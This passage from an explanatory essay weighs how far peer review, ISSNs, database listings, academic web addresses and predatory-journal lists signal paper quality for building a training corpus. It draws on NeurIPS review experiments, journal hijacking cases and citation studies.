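for three reviewers. That is close to what NeurIPS measured in 2021, when the average scores from two separate committees had a correlation of 0.59. The near match is partly luck, since the journals in the meta-analysis mostly have nothing to do with machine learning, but it suggests that a panel is a good deal more consistent than κ = 0.17 makes it sound.

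NeurIPS has twice tested the consistency of its peer review by sending some submissions to two committees. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who chaired the 2014 conference, describe the first test in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They did this with 170 of 1,678 submissions, and accepted a paper if either committee wanted it. The 2021 organisers repeated the test with 882 papers and didn't tell the reviewers which papers had a duplicate.

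The 2021 committees disagreed about 23.0% of the papers. Random decisions at the same acceptance rate would have produced 35.1% disagreement, so κ is $1 - 23.0/35.1$, or about 0.35. In 2014 the equivalent figures were 25.9% and 37.5%. The second committee in 2021 rejected 50.6% of the papers that the first accepted, which is the result most people remember, but it accepted only 14.9% of the papers that the first rejected. A paper accepted by the first committee was therefore about 3.3 times as likely as a rejected one to be accepted by the second. A corpus builder who could choose only between accepted and rejected submissions should prefer the accepted ones.

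Reviewers can agree about things other than whether a paper's claims are true. *Structured peer review*, a trial at 23 Elsevier journals, asked reviewers of 107 manuscripts the same list of questions. They agreed most often, 72% of the time, about the manuscript's flow and structure. They agreed 53% of the time about whether the data supported the conclusions and 52% about whether the statistics were appropriate. These percentages include chance agreement, so the gap is a rough guide at best, but it suggests that the "peer-reviewed" label predicts good presentation better than correct claims.

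Reviewers may also respond to who wrote the paper. *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) describes a 1982 experiment in which Peters and Ceci resubmitted twelve published psychology articles to the journals that had printed them, replacing the prestigious affiliations with obscure invented ones. Three of 38 editors and reviewers noticed the resubmissions. Nine papers went on to full review, and the journals rejected eight, mostly for "serious methodological flaws". The rejections are weaker evidence of bias than they look, because prestigious journals reject most submissions and would have rejected most of the nine even if they had chosen at random.

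### Whether selective venues publish better papers

If acceptance carries information, a stricter venue might carry more. The NeurIPS data let us check this for one conference, because the committees also marked the papers they would move up or down, and chose a few for talks ("orals" and "spotlights"):

| What the conference accepts | Acceptance rate | Agreement beyond chance (κ) | Accepted papers that the other committee would reject |
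|---|---|---|---|
| Orals and spotlights only | 3.1% | 0.08 | 88.8% |
| Accepted papers, without the borderline ones | 16.0% | 0.25 | 63.2% |
| Accepted papers, as in 2021 | 22.7% | 0.35 | 50.6% |
| Accepted papers plus borderline rejections | 34.4% | 0.35 | 42.7% |

The two committees chose 29 and 25 papers for talks, and only three papers were on both lists. Beygelzimer and colleagues suggest that picking highlights is more subjective than scoring a paper because it involves considerations like broad interest. The committees agreed much more about the bottom half of submissions than about the top few percent. This suggests that a builder who keeps only the most prestigious papers discards a lot of text without being much more certain about the quality of the papers that remain.

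Journals might differ from conferences here, because authors tend to submit to the best journal they think will take their work. A high-ranking journal then starts with better submissions, and its editors can insist on more. Traag's evidence for such selection concerned citations, which aren't the same as reliability. *Improving the peer-review process and editorial quality* (Margalida and Colomer, 2016) examined something closer to reliability, the proportion of corrections that journals publish. That proportion appeared to be independent of impact factor across 16 leading journals, and it rose in *Nature*, *Science* and *PNAS* between 1993 and 2014.

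Corrections are an imperfect measure of errors, however, because a journal that prints more of them may have more errors, more readers looking for errors, or editors more willing to admit them. If prestigious journals had fewer errors but closer scrutiny, the two effects could cancel out. All 16 were also top journals, so the result doesn't bear on the gap between a decent journal and a terrible one. Bohannon's sting does, and the difference between its two lists was large (45% against 82%).

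### Whether reviewing is getting worse

ICLR had about 1,000 submissions in 2018 and more than 19,000 for 2026, and many researchers believe that the quality of reviewing has fallen as a result. Kuznetsov and colleagues tested this on samples of 1,000 reviews per conference and year, from ICLR, NeurIPS and a reviewing system for language-processing conferences. They scored each review on six measures, including its length, how many concrete requests it makes and how often it points to a specific part of the paper. Neither the median score nor the scores of the worst tenth of reviews declined consistently. The scores agreed moderately well with human ratings of how useful a review was (correlations of 0.5 to 0.8). One explanation they give for the complaints is that more people get a bad review as the number of papers grows, even if the share of bad reviews stays the same.

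None of the six measures checks whether the reviewer was right. The best evidence on errors that reviewers missed comes from Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025). *To Err Is Human* describes an error checker they built from GPT-5 and ran on 2,500 published papers from ICLR, NeurIPS and the journal TMLR. The checker found an average of 4.66 objective mistakes per paper, such as wrong formulas and miscalculated tables, and at least one in 99.2% of papers. Human experts confirmed 83.2% of a sample of 316 flagged mistakes. In a separate test the checker found 60% of planted errors, so it probably undercounts. Most mistakes were minor, but between 24% and 36% of papers, depending on the venue, had one that might change how a reader interprets the results.

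The average number of errors per accepted NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025, and Bianchi and colleagues also found a rise when they looked only at the first ten pages. Reviews could have stayed just as good while papers became longer, more mathematical or more hurried. Bianchi and colleagues found plenty of errors in accepted papers, but they didn't check rejected ones, so their figures don't show how many more errors those have.

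### Reviews that language models write

Some reviewers now use language models to help with their reviews. *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that at least 15.8% of ICLR 2024 reviews were AI-assisted, that these reviews gave higher scores, and that the papers were more likely to be accepted. In its own analysis of ICLR and NeurIPS, AI-assisted reviews were longer, with more summary of the paper and less discussion of its originality. Summarising a paper does little to check it, so a review of this kind adds little to the value of "peer-reviewed" as a sign of quality.

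But a reviewer can also ask a model to look for mistakes, and recent models are good at this. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71, and the worst, a commercial reviewing tool, caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the authors had reported every measure they took. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) ran a similar test on astrophysics and machine-learning papers, and the two best systems detected between 61% and 81% of the errors. Two open-weights models tuned for reviewing machine-learning papers detected less than 3%.

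The BMJ reviewers found about 30% of major errors, but the papers and errors were different, so the comparison is loose. It also leaves out false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers, and he didn't measure how many of the others were correct. Still, I expect a careful reviewer with a strong model to catch more errors than a careful reviewer without one.

A corpus builder could also run such a check directly instead of relying on journals. GPT-5.5 cost Litvak about $0.30 per paper, so checking the 40 million papers in peS2o would cost roughly $12 million. The cheapest model he tried cost $0.004 per paper, or $160,000 for the same collection, and caught 36 of the 100 errors.

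### What the label supports when everyone is honest

If authors report what they did, reviewers read what they receive, and no editor is working for a paper mill, peer review is decent evidence that people in the field found the paper intelligible and its methods defensible. It also improves some papers, which acceptance figures don't capture. A reviewer who notices biased randomization can't repair the trial, but can make the authors admit the problem and soften their conclusion, so that the published text is more accurate than the submitted one. Authors who expect criticism may also take more care before they submit.

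The "peer-reviewed" label adds little to the authors' word when a claim depends on data only they have seen. A reviewer can't distinguish an accidental spreadsheet error from a correct result unless the number is implausible.

The effect of filtering a corpus on the label depends heavily on whether authors resubmit rejected papers. In the earlier million-paper example, 45% of honest but careless papers carried the label, and filtering on it cut their share from 9.7% to 4.9%. That 45% happens to match the directory publishers' acceptance rate for a single submission in the sting. If careless authors try up to three such journals, 83% of their papers end up with the label, and the same filter cuts the careless share only to 8.6%.

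## What an ISSN, a database listing or an academic web address shows

Peer review works unevenly, but it involves somebody reading the paper. The labels that a program can look up most easily don't guarantee that, because they belong to a whole journal or institution.

### Who gets an ISSN

ISO's *Information and documentation*, the international standard for ISSNs, covers newspapers, magazines and some websites and databases as well as scholarly journals. These can have an ISSN whatever their business model and whether or not they are still being published.

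The last of the eight digits is a check digit. To test a number, multiply the first seven digits by 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2, add the results, and add the check digit. The total has to be a multiple of 11. For the journal *Arctic*, whose ISSN is 0004-0843, the non-zero terms give

$$(4 \times 5) + (8 \times 3) + (4 \times 2) + 3 = 55 = 5 \times 11.$$

This catches a mistyped digit. It can't catch somebody who copies a real number from another journal.

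National centres, most of them in national libraries, assign ISSNs. The ISSN International Centre in Paris coordinates the national centres and deals directly with publishers in countries without one. Its *2025 Activity Report* (2026) gives a total of 96 member states. In 2025 the French centre assigned 7,428 numbers, the American centre 4,457 and the Bahraini centre three. The report's Chinese summary, *2025 年年度报告* (2026), gives a total of 2,442,601 confirmed numbers in the register, including 44,504 that the network added that year.

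The conditions for getting an ISSN are light. Under the ISSN International Centre's *Guidelines for publishers*, a publisher must provide its name and address, proof that the publication exists, and a fee of €25 to €50. A request takes about 20 working days, or at most five for double the fee. An online journal must normally have published its first issue, with at least five articles. None of the required documents concern peer review.

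Staff at the centres don't assess the articles either. According to the German National Library's *Does the issue of an ISSN represent a statement on the quality*, they check only whether the publication meets the formal definition of a serial. Béquet (2016), the director of the International Centre, wrote in *Questionable Practices in Scholarly Publishing* that national centres are "not entitled to assess the quality of scholarly publications".

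She also explained that the network had to spell this out because, from 2012, centres began to get requests from journals with false addresses, invented editors, real scholars listed on the board without their knowledge, and plagiarised articles. The network responded by checking journals' identities. A centre can refuse a number if misleading information prevents it from identifying the publication, delay assigning one until enough articles exist, and revoke a number if it discovers the deception later. The International Centre's guidelines also count false claims about database listings or authorship as misleading. These rules give a centre no grounds to act against a journal that describes itself truthfully but publishes worthless papers.

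Enforcement of ISSN rules is uneven. India's ISSN centre, which faced a surge of requests from questionable publishers, began requiring print journals to register first with the country's Registrar of Newspapers, but that office doesn't register online journals. In 2025 the US centre was still reporting problems with publishers' disputes, diverted journals and bulk requests.

Revoking an ISSN doesn't stop a fake journal that has copied the number from a real one. In 2015 a young Polish scholar contacted the ISSN International Centre after submitting a manuscript to *Jökull Journal*, a fake whose homepage displayed the ISSN of *Jökull*, a real Icelandic journal. Cancelling the number would have hurt only the real journal, but looking it up can expose the fake. The Centre's *The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) stresses the crucial role of ISSN* repeats COPE's advice to check that the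 number is genuine and doesn't belong to another publication. Masaryk University's *The journal provides an ISSN on its website* adds that details such as the publisher and the frequency of publication should match the journal's site.

A builder could automate those checks, and the register is accurate enough to support them. Research Information's *Expanding networks, strengthening data, transforming services* reports an error rate of 1.39% in 2025. An ISSN is probably most useful for linking a paper to other records about its journal, which it does more safely than the journal's name does. Any information about quality is in those other records.

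### How databases choose journals

A database listing involves much more scrutiny. Elsevier describes how it selects journals for its database Scopus in *Content policy and selection*. A journal must publish peer-reviewed content and describe its review process publicly. It also needs an ISSN, a regular schedule, a publication history, English titles and abstracts, and a statement on publication ethics. If it passes, a board of subject experts judges it on editorial policy, content, standing, regularity and online availability. Some of these criteria concern the text, such as the academic contribution and readability of articles, while others concern the journal that publishes it, such as the geographical spread of the editors and the quality of the homepage.

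Clarivate, which owns Web of Science, has in-house editors decide which journals to list. Its *Journal evaluation process and selection criteria* sets out 24 quality criteria and four impact criteria. The editors first verify the ISSN, the publisher's physical address and the commitment to peer review. Later they check the articles for signs of deficient review, such as weak methods, papers outside the journal's scope and irrelevant citations. They do not try "to enforce ethical and plagiarism standards", though they investigate questionable content when necessary.

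A journal that meets the 24 quality criteria enters the Emerging Sources Citation Index, and one that also meets the four impact criteria can move to a more prestigious "flagship" index. The impact criteria concern citations and influence, so a builder who takes only flagship journals selects for more citations and gets no additional check of the papers. Clarivate currently puts every newly accepted journal in the lower index and moves few up, so a recently accepted journal's place there is weak evidence of its quality.

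MEDLINE, the US National Library of Medicine's index of biomedical journals, uses a committee of outside experts to assess each journal's science and editorial standards. PubMed, the search service that contains MEDLINE, also covers articles from journals that the committee has not selected, many of them through PubMed Central. A PubMed listing is therefore a weaker sign of quality than a MEDLINE listing, and The Pile used PubMed.

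The Directory of Open Access Journals assesses applications against published rules on licensing, editorial boards and peer review, and sets no citation threshold. It tightened its rules after Bohannon's sting, asked the journals already listed to apply again, and in 2016 removed about 3,300 that hadn't done so. The 45% acceptance rate in the sting therefore applies to the directory under its older, looser rules.

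The directory and Scopus list rather different journals. Castillo-Nuñez, Minchon-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Editorial Predictors of the Discontinuation of Open Access Scientific Journals in Scopus*, matched the two lists in June 2025. Of the directory's 21,751 journals, 8,672 (about 40%) had active coverage in Scopus, so a builder who required both listings would lose the rest. Some journals are missing from Scopus because of poor quality, but others are missing because they lack English abstracts or never applied.

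Expert selection also misses problems that a quick search would find. Scopus began indexing a journal called *Science of Law* in July 2024. Retraction Watch's *Scopus indexed a journal with a fake editorial board* reports that three of its listed editors did not appear in the directories of the American universities they supposedly worked for. Elsevier agreed to remove the journal after Retraction Watch asked about it.

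### How databases remove journals

Scopus re-evaluates a journal if researchers raise valid concerns or if a statistical model flags unusual patterns in its output, citations or authorship. It stops adding the journal's papers while the board decides. Rew (2026), a long-serving board member, reports in *Policy Development and the SCOPUS Citation System* that 990 titles were investigated between 2016 and 2020. That is about one for every 27 of the roughly 27,000 active journals that The Publication Plan's *Hijacked journals* (2024) counts in Scopus. Scopus also treats a journal that has changed significantly, such as in ownership or editorial control, as a new one that may have to apply again. This rule could stop buyers like the network that acquired 36 journals from inheriting their listings, if Scopus learns of the sale.

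Web of Science puts a suspect journal "on hold" and stops indexing its new papers. Clarivate's *Why journals are put on hold in Web of Science Core Collection* reports that around 85% of journals on hold are eventually delisted, and that most holds last about six weeks. That high a rate suggests that Clarivate uses holds only when the evidence is already strong. This protects good journals from false alarms, but it probably also means that some bad ones stay listed for a long time before a hold.

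When either database removes a journal, it deletes the papers already listed only in the most serious cases. Clarivate's *Editorial policies, category change requests, and appeals process* says that a delisted journal normally has to wait at least two years before it can apply again, and that Clarivate won't go back and add the papers it skipped. Scopus keeps old papers as part of the scientific record, which makes sense for a historical archive. Many of these papers are probably fine, but a builder who exports papers from Scopus also gets the ones that led to the removal.

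Cortegiani and colleagues examined 317 journals that Scopus had dropped over publication concerns. According to a summary in The Publication Plan (2020), the journals received significantly more citations per year and per document after removal than before. A citation-based filter like Galactica's would therefore not necessarily exclude a delisted journal.

A publisher can also regain a listing by cleaning up. Clarivate lifted its hold on *Heliyon*, a journal that publishes thousands of papers across many fields, on 14 May 2026. According to Retraction Watch's *Clarivate removes hold on mega-journal Heliyon after internal audit, 650+ retractions*, the journal had by then retracted more than 650 articles over problems that included compromised peer review and manipulated citations. Web of Science will index everything *Heliyon* published during the hold. The retractions make the remaining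 papers more trustworthy, but someone who looks up the journal today sees only that Web of Science covers it.

A "listed" journal may be listed now, may have been listed when the paper appeared, or may have been listed at some point. Suppose a decent journal changes hands in 2022 and a database drops it in 2024. A rule that requires a current listing excludes its good papers from 2015, while a rule that requires a listing at the date of publication lets in its bad ones from 2023. A more careful dataset builder would use the listing dates and also exclude papers from the last year or two before a journal's removal. This would lose some sound papers, but few journals are affected.

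Castillo-Nuñez and colleagues found that Scopus had discontinued only 58 of the 8,730 journals in both databases for quality reasons, or 0.66%. That rate depends on how closely Scopus checks journals, so it doesn't show that the other 99.34% are good. It also leaves out journals that the directory had already removed.

In the study, Scopus had discontinued 1.6% of journals that charged extra fees beyond the standard publication charge, against 0.6% of the others. Having a plagiarism-detection policy made no difference, which suggests that the policies a journal declares about itself predict little, though Scopus asks for several such declarations. The strongest predictor was an earlier discontinuation, but that result looks circular because the count of discontinuations seems to include the event it is meant to predict.

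A respected journal can lose the label by changing its review procedure. Since 2023 *eLife*, a biology journal, has published papers together with their reviews, without a final decision to accept or reject. Scopus responded by moving all *eLife* papers from that year on into its preprint collection. A corpus builder who keeps only journals from the main Scopus collection therefore excludes those papers, even though their reviews are public.

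### Hijacked journals

A hijacked journal is one whose identity somebody else has taken over. Abalkina's *Journal hijacking* describes two methods. The hijacker can build a website for a journal that has little or no online presence, copying its title, ISSN and other details, or register a journal's lapsed domain. Either way, the fake journal offers fast publication for a fee, without peer review.

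The *Russian Law Journal* is an example of the second method. It stopped publishing in 2021, its domain expired at the end of 2022, and by January 2023 an imitation was running at the old address. Clarivate's public list of indexed journals still linked to that address, so an author who followed the link would have reached the fake. By May 2023 Web of Science held 59 papers under the journal's name dated 2022 and 2023. Abalkina concluded that all of them potentially came from the hijackers, because the real journal had already closed. The fake went on to accept hundreds of papers in unrelated disciplines.

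Every label in this section would have supported those papers. The ISSN belonged to a real journal, the database listed it, and the address was the one on record. The labels agreed because they all came from the same stolen identity. That matters for the arithmetic of likelihood ratios. If fabricated papers carry each of three labels half as often as sound papers do, and the labels are independent, a paper with all three has a combined ratio of

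$$0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.125.$$

But if a hijacker gets all three labels at once, the second and third add no evidence, and the ratio stays at 0.5. Counting them separately would then make a fake look four times safer than it is.

The Hijacked Journal Checker, a public spreadsheet that Abalkina and Retraction Watch (2022) started, lists each fake journal beside the real one it imitates. It had a little over 100 entries in May 2022 and passed 400 in December 2025. In most entries the fake shows the same ISSN as the real journal, so blocking that ISSN would remove both. A corpus builder has to match on the web address instead, which isn't possible if the corpus stores each paper's ISSN but not the address it came from. The checker also keeps addresses that the hijackers have since abandoned, which helps with old crawls.

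*This is a screenshot of the paper in Scopus*, an exercise in spotting papers from fake journals, shows the Scopus record of a paper from a fake version of the *Baltic Journal of Law and Politics*. The record has the real journal's title and ISSN, a volume, page numbers and a DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers register for a paper. Nobody had registered that DOI. Checking that DOIs exist is easy and would have caught this paper, but it would miss others because some people who run fake journals register real DOIs.

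In *Challenges posed by hijacked journals in Scopus*, Abalkina (2024) found 67 hijacked journals that had entered the database since 2013, about 0.25% of its active journals. In 33 cases Scopus had indexed unauthorised papers, in 23 the journal's profile linked to the fake site, and in 11 both had happened. As of September 2023, 41 were still in Scopus. The number of journals may understate how many papers are involved, because hijacked journals accept almost anything. Abalkina told Retraction Watch that some of those with papers in Scopus could earn over $1 million within several months.

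Scopus deleted every link to a journal's homepage in December 2023. This stopped it from sending authors to fake sites, but hijackers still got papers into the database. In an earlier case, Scopus removed 112 papers that a fake journal had published from 2018 to 2020, after a complaint. According to Retraction Watch's *How did content from a hijacked journal end up in one of* (2020), Scopus indexed another fake paper within days and still held many from 2017 and earlier.

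Papers published by journal hijackers can also spread to collections that rely on the databases. Abalkina found hundreds of them in the World Health Organization's library of COVID-19 research, which drew on Scopus, Web of Science and MEDLINE.

### What an academic web address covers

What an academic web address shows depends on who may register the domain. EDUCAUSE, a US association for computing in higher education, manages .edu and since 2001 has given new names only to accredited American colleges and universities, though earlier holders could keep theirs. In Britain, Jisc, which runs the universities' shared network, manages .ac.uk for universities, colleges and some research bodies. Not every country has an equivalent.

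A filter for .edu or .ac addresses would miss some journals on the checker's list of originals. *Arctic* is on the University of Calgary's site, which ends in .ca, and *Boletín de Literatura Oral* is on the University of Jaén's, which ends in .es. The filter would find the engineering journal of the American International University-Bangladesh, whose site ends in .edu although the university isn't in the United States. A hand-checked list of domains, like the one made for Galactica, avoids these problems but takes more work.

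The check covers the institution but not its individual pages, which may include lecture notes, student essays, theses, press releases, staff members' personal pages and club minutes. Many universities also host journals, some edited by students, and run repositories, archives where their researchers deposit papers. Béquet cites a registry that counted 4,278 repositories in 2016. A repository can hold both peer-reviewed papers and papers that nobody has reviewed.

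Unreviewed documents aren't necessarily worse. Neither of the following shows any sign of peer review. Rew's history of the Scopus board, a working paper on the University of Southampton's repository, contains details from internal meetings that few journals would print. Masaryk University's page on checking an ISSN is a short lesson with examples and probably has more teaching value than the average journal article. Although an academic address is a weak label for truth, it may be a decent one for teaching value, since universities publish a lot of explanatory material.

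Imitators exploit trust in university names. One fake journal in the checker uses the address nhn.leidenunivnl.org, which resembles that of Leiden University in the Netherlands. Another uses periodicos.ulbra.org, while the real journal is at periodicos.ulbra.br. A third uses journals.kozminski.cems-j.com, which contains the name of Kozminski University in Warsaw. Whoever registers a domain, in this case cems-j.com, can put any words to the left of it. A program that searches addresses for university names would therefore accept all three, but one that compares the registered domain with a list of real ones would reject them.

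Strangers can also publish on a university's real site. A university may have thousands of subdomains, the names to the left of its registered domain. If a laboratory points one of them at a commercial hosting service, then cancels the account and forgets to delete the pointer, some services let another customer claim the abandoned account and publish anything at the university's address. Neglected blogs, wikis and upload forms offer easier ways in. Gambling sites and essay-writing services value these places because search engines tend to rank pages on university sites highly.

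Journals sometimes lose their whole domains, a related problem whose rate has been measured. In 2015 John Bohannon, who ran the 2013 sting, examined about 12,000 indexed journals. Plagiarism Today's *How to Steal an Entire Academic Journal* reports that somebody had recently taken over the domains of 24, or 0.2%. Two of these led to fake journals in operation, and at least one more led to a half-finished site that accepted manuscripts. Most of the others had gone to ordinary domain buyers. The rate for university subdomains may be quite different, because a university has many more of them to keep track of.

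A builder can estimate that rate directly by sampling the crawl. If a random sample of 300 documents from academic addresses contains no planted pages, the true share $p$ is probably below 1%, because

$$(1 - 0.01)^{300} \approx 0.05.$$

If 1% of the documents were planted, a sample of 300 would miss them all only about one time in twenty. But 1% of the 108 million PDFs in Dolma 3 would still be about a million documents. Ordinary spam filters should catch most gambling pages, since their text looks nothing like scholarship. Fluent advertising for essay-writing services would be harder to catch.

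### Which label has the most checking behind it

A database listing is the strongest of the three signals, because people with some knowledge of the field have looked at a sample of the journal's articles and may look again. But a journal can stay listed after it stops meeting the standards it was listed for. A restricted academic domain comes next. Accreditation is demanding and a university has a reputation to protect, but neither involves checking what each student or employee puts online. I would put the ISSN last, because almost anyone with five articles, a real address and the fee can get one.

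A builder with a different goal would rank the three labels differently. The ISSN is the best one for identifying a journal. An academic address is probably better than a database listing for finding explanations written for beginners, since Scopus and Web of Science mainly select original research.

All three labels can miss a sound journal. A small natural-history society might print four articles a year in the local language, carefully edited by two retired botanists. Its website is on a commercial host. It has never applied for an ISSN, so it can't enter Scopus or Web of Science. Even with an ISSN, it would need English abstracts, and Web of Science would require its references to be in Roman script. The editors would also have to show that enough researchers in the field want to publish there. These rules help an international database serve its users, but they don't test whether the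 botanists identified the plants correctly.

Journals like this one are common enough to matter. Rew describes a 2020 project to combine Scopus with Japanese government records from more than 3,600 local publications. Scopus listed only 40% of them. One associate professor had about 70 publications in the Japanese database and six in Scopus. A dataset builder who included only what Scopus lists would lose most of that researcher's work.

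Lists of bad journals don't solve the problem either. The ISSN International Centre's *Avoiding predatory publishers* (2022) warns that they can include honest publishers that lack money. For unlabelled journals, a builder might do better to assess the papers themselves, with the kind of model-based check that Litvak ran for about $0.30 a paper. Neither that check nor any of the three labels would show whether the botanists really saw the plants.

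A small journal that earns an ISSN and a listing also becomes a target for hijackers, who prefer journals that are niche, print-only or in a local language, partly because few people would notice a copy. Abalkina points out that if the real journal exists only on paper, the fake site becomes its only visible presence online. A web crawler looking for the journal would then find only the hijacker's papers.

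## Predatory journals and the lists that name them

Corpus builders can also use venue labels to exclude papers from journals listed as predatory. This improves a corpus only if the list makers can recognise such journals and the papers in them are worse than papers elsewhere.

### What makes a journal predatory

Jeffrey Beall, the librarian whose list Bohannon used in his sting, coined the term "predatory journal" around 2010, but for years it had no agreed meaning. In April 2019, 43 researchers, publishers, funders, librarians and patients from ten countries met in Ottawa to define it. In *Predatory journals*, Grudniewicz, Moher and Cobey (2019) explain the need for a shared definition with an example from medicine. Doctors once had three definitions of a dangerous bulge in the aorta, and estimates of how common it was varied fourfold depending on which definition was used.

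Under the Ottawa definition, predatory journals and publishers "prioritize self-interest at the expense of scholarship". They also do some or all of the following:

- They give false or misleading information, such as fake impact factors or false claims of indexing.
- They depart from best editorial practice, for example by having no retraction policy.
- They hide how they operate, who runs them or what they charge.
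- They solicit manuscripts aggressively, often from people in unrelated fields.

Grudniewicz and colleagues deliberately left journal quality and intent to deceive out of their definition of a predatory journal, because an underfunded journal can look just like a dishonest one. Their most controversial choice was to leave out the quality of peer review as well. They thought it was impossible to assess from outside, since many legitimate journals also keep their reviews private. "Predatory" therefore describes a journal's conduct, and someone can apply the label correctly without reading any of the journal's articles.

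Siler (2020), in *There is no black and white definition of predatory publishing*, argues that legitimacy comes in degrees. He analysed 11,450 journals on a list sold by the company Cabells that records each journal's violations. Some journals had many severe violations, such as false claims about their editors, while others had only minor ones, such as careless copy-editing. He also describes "grey" publishers, which fall between the good lists and the bad ones, and includes the large open-access publishers MDPI and Frontiers because critics say their peer review is too permissive. Two careful compilers of a yes-or-no list could reasonably draw the line at different points in this range.

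Paper mills, journal hijackers and poor but honest journals can resemble predatory journals. Paper mills sell papers that still need a journal to publish them, whereas predatory journals sell publication. Hijackers use another journal's identity, while most predatory journals use names of their own. A poor but honest journal may have a clumsy website and missing policies, but its claims about what it does are true. According to a staff member at the Directory of Open Access Journals who commented on Siler's article, staff there see many journals like this, and people are often too quick to call them predatory.

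### How much they publish

The best-known estimate of how many articles predatory journals publish is now old. Shen and Björk (2015), in *'Predatory' open access*, used Beall's list to find more than 11,000 journals, then collected article counts from the websites of a sample of 613. They estimated that predatory journals published 53,000 articles in 2010 and 420,000 in 2014, when about 8,000 of the journals were active.

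Beall stopped updating his list in 2017. Khanna and Willinsky (2022) estimated from a sample of its publishers that the final version covered 30,968 journals. Almost 62% of the sampled journals had never published anything, and 32% had published articles. They found an average of 62.8 articles per journal for 2016. If that average applies to every journal with articles, the total for the year was roughly 620,000.

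Newer figures mostly count journals. Cabells had 15,470 on its list in 2021 and 20,274 in January 2026. A list can grow because predatory journals multiply or because its compilers have checked more of them, so these numbers don't show how many articles the journals publish now. When Khanna and Willinsky tried the web addresses on Beall's list, about a third no longer worked, but an older web crawl may still contain those journals' papers.

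### What the articles are like

Few researchers have read articles in predatory journals and compared them with articles elsewhere. Nieminen and Uribe (2021), in *The Quality of Statistical Reporting and Data Presentation in Predatory Dental Journals*, scored 150 dental papers from 0 to 10 on how well they described their statistical methods and presented their data. The 50 from predatory journals averaged 2.5, the 50 from legitimate open-access journals 4.8, and the 50 from leading subscription journals 5.6. Only 42% of the predatory articles had a section on statistical analysis, while nearly all the others did.

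The scores overlap considerably. The standard deviation was 1.4 for the predatory articles and 1.8 for the legitimate open-access ones. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the chance that a random predatory article beats a random legitimate one is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{2.5 - 4.8}{\sqrt{1.4^2 + 1.8^2}}\right) \approx 0.16,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. About one time in six, then, the predatory article is the better reported of the two.

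The comparison probably exaggerates the difference somewhat. All 100 articles from the legitimate journals were randomised trials, which have detailed reporting guidelines. The predatory journals published few trials, so Nieminen and Uribe accepted any quantitative study from them. They also counted a journal as predatory only if it was missing from the main databases and its publisher was on Beall's list, which excludes borderline cases. The checklist measures reporting, so a paper with wrong statistics could still score well.

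Studies in other fields had similar findings. The largest covered 1,907 biomedical articles in more than 200 presumed predatory journals. According to *Dealing with predatory journal articles captured in systematic reviews*, the articles were far worse overall than those in other journals, though some were of similar quality. Researchers had registered 14% of the clinical trials. Nieminen and Uribe cite a study that found more statistical errors in predatory social-science journals than in others. *Predatory nursing journals* cites a comparison of three such journals that found substantial plagiarism. Copied text may do little harm to a corpus that already has the original, and deduplication might remove the copy.

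Much of the evidence on language concerns the journals' websites. *Potential predatory and legitimate biomedical journals* reports at least ten times as many spelling and grammar errors on the home pages of suspected predatory journals as on those of legitimate ones, and suggests that some may come from translation into English. A 2026 review for doctors in Malaysia, *Journal indexation and predatory publishing*, warns that crude websites and poor language are no longer reliable signs of a predatory journal, because publishers can now generate polished sites with AI.

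The predatory label is better evidence of missing checks than of bad text. In the sting, most of the publishers on Beall's list that reached a decision accepted the flawed paper. But authors submit good papers to these journals too. Research-integrity investigator Jennifer Byrne told Lius, in *AI Helps Flag Potentially Problematic Journals for the First Time*, that some researchers can't afford the fees at mainstream journals. She worries more about problem journals that look respectable.

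The label is therefore decent evidence of poor reporting. It is weaker evidence that a paper's claims are false, since the studies above assessed the published articles without repeating the research. It is unclear how much of the difference comes from the journals rather than the authors they attract, but a builder who only wants to predict quality doesn't need to know.

### How far the lists agree

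*Measuring Citations to Predatory Journals at Scale* (Florath, 2026) checks the references of arXiv papers against nine lists of predatory journals. Florath collected the bibliography files of 167,727 submissions from 2025, or 59% of that year's total. These files had 113 million entries, but many authors attach an entire reference database and cite only a little of it, so Florath counted only the 8.7 million references cited in the papers' text.

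His software, Aletheia-Probe, looks up the journal or conference of each reference in 22 sources. Besides the nine predatory lists, they include eight lists of legitimate venues, such as Scopus, and three databases whose publication and citation patterns can count for or against a venue. The last two sources, on hijacked journals and retractions, don't count toward the result. Each of the other sources that contains the venue gives a predatory or legitimate result, with a confidence between 0 and 1. The software calls a venue predatory only if at least one predatory list names it and the confidences for "predatory" add up to more than those for "legitimate".

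Of the 8.7 million references, 5,911 (0.068%) match at least one predatory list. The software found a confident venue match for 4.3 million references, and 2,197 of these (0.051%) received the strict predatory verdict. About 1.15% of submissions cite at least one venue with that verdict.

For each list, Florath then removed its vote and checked how often the remaining sources still returned a predatory verdict:

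| Predatory list | References matched | Still predatory without the list's own vote |
|---|---|---|
| KSCIEN, publishers | 102 | 98.0% |
| predatoryjournals.org | 121 | 94.2% |
| Beall's list | 2,320 | 63.6% |
| KSCIEN, single journals | 2,202 | 61.9% |
| Algerian national list | 4,125 | 19.8% |
| Indian list of cloned journals, Group II | 229 | 2.2% |
| KSCIEN, conferences | 53 | 0% |
| Indian list of delisted journals | 30 | 0% |
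| Indian list of cloned journals, Group I | 7 | 0% |

These percentages measure agreement, and a list that disagrees with the others may still be right. But the choice of lists strongly affects the count. Dropping the Algerian government's list, which accounts for 70% of all the matches, would cut the broad count in half, from 5,911 to 2,961. The strict count is steadier, and leaving out any one source moves it to between 1,834 and 2,680.

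Many of the Algerian list's matches come from one journal name. The list includes a *Journal of Scientific Computing*, apparently meaning a cloned site with a different ISSN from the respected Springer journal of that name. All 1,719 references to the Springer journal matched the list. The strict count was unaffected because the legitimate votes outweighed the match, but a builder who removed every journal named on the list would have lost the Springer journal.

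Florath checked for such errors among the 2,723 references that first received the strict verdict. He could check only the 1,357 that had an ISSN, and in 534 of those (39.4%, or 19.6% of the total) the ISSN didn't match the listed journal. Removing the faulty votes left 2,197 references with the strict verdict, but he could confirm the journal's identity for only 33 of them.

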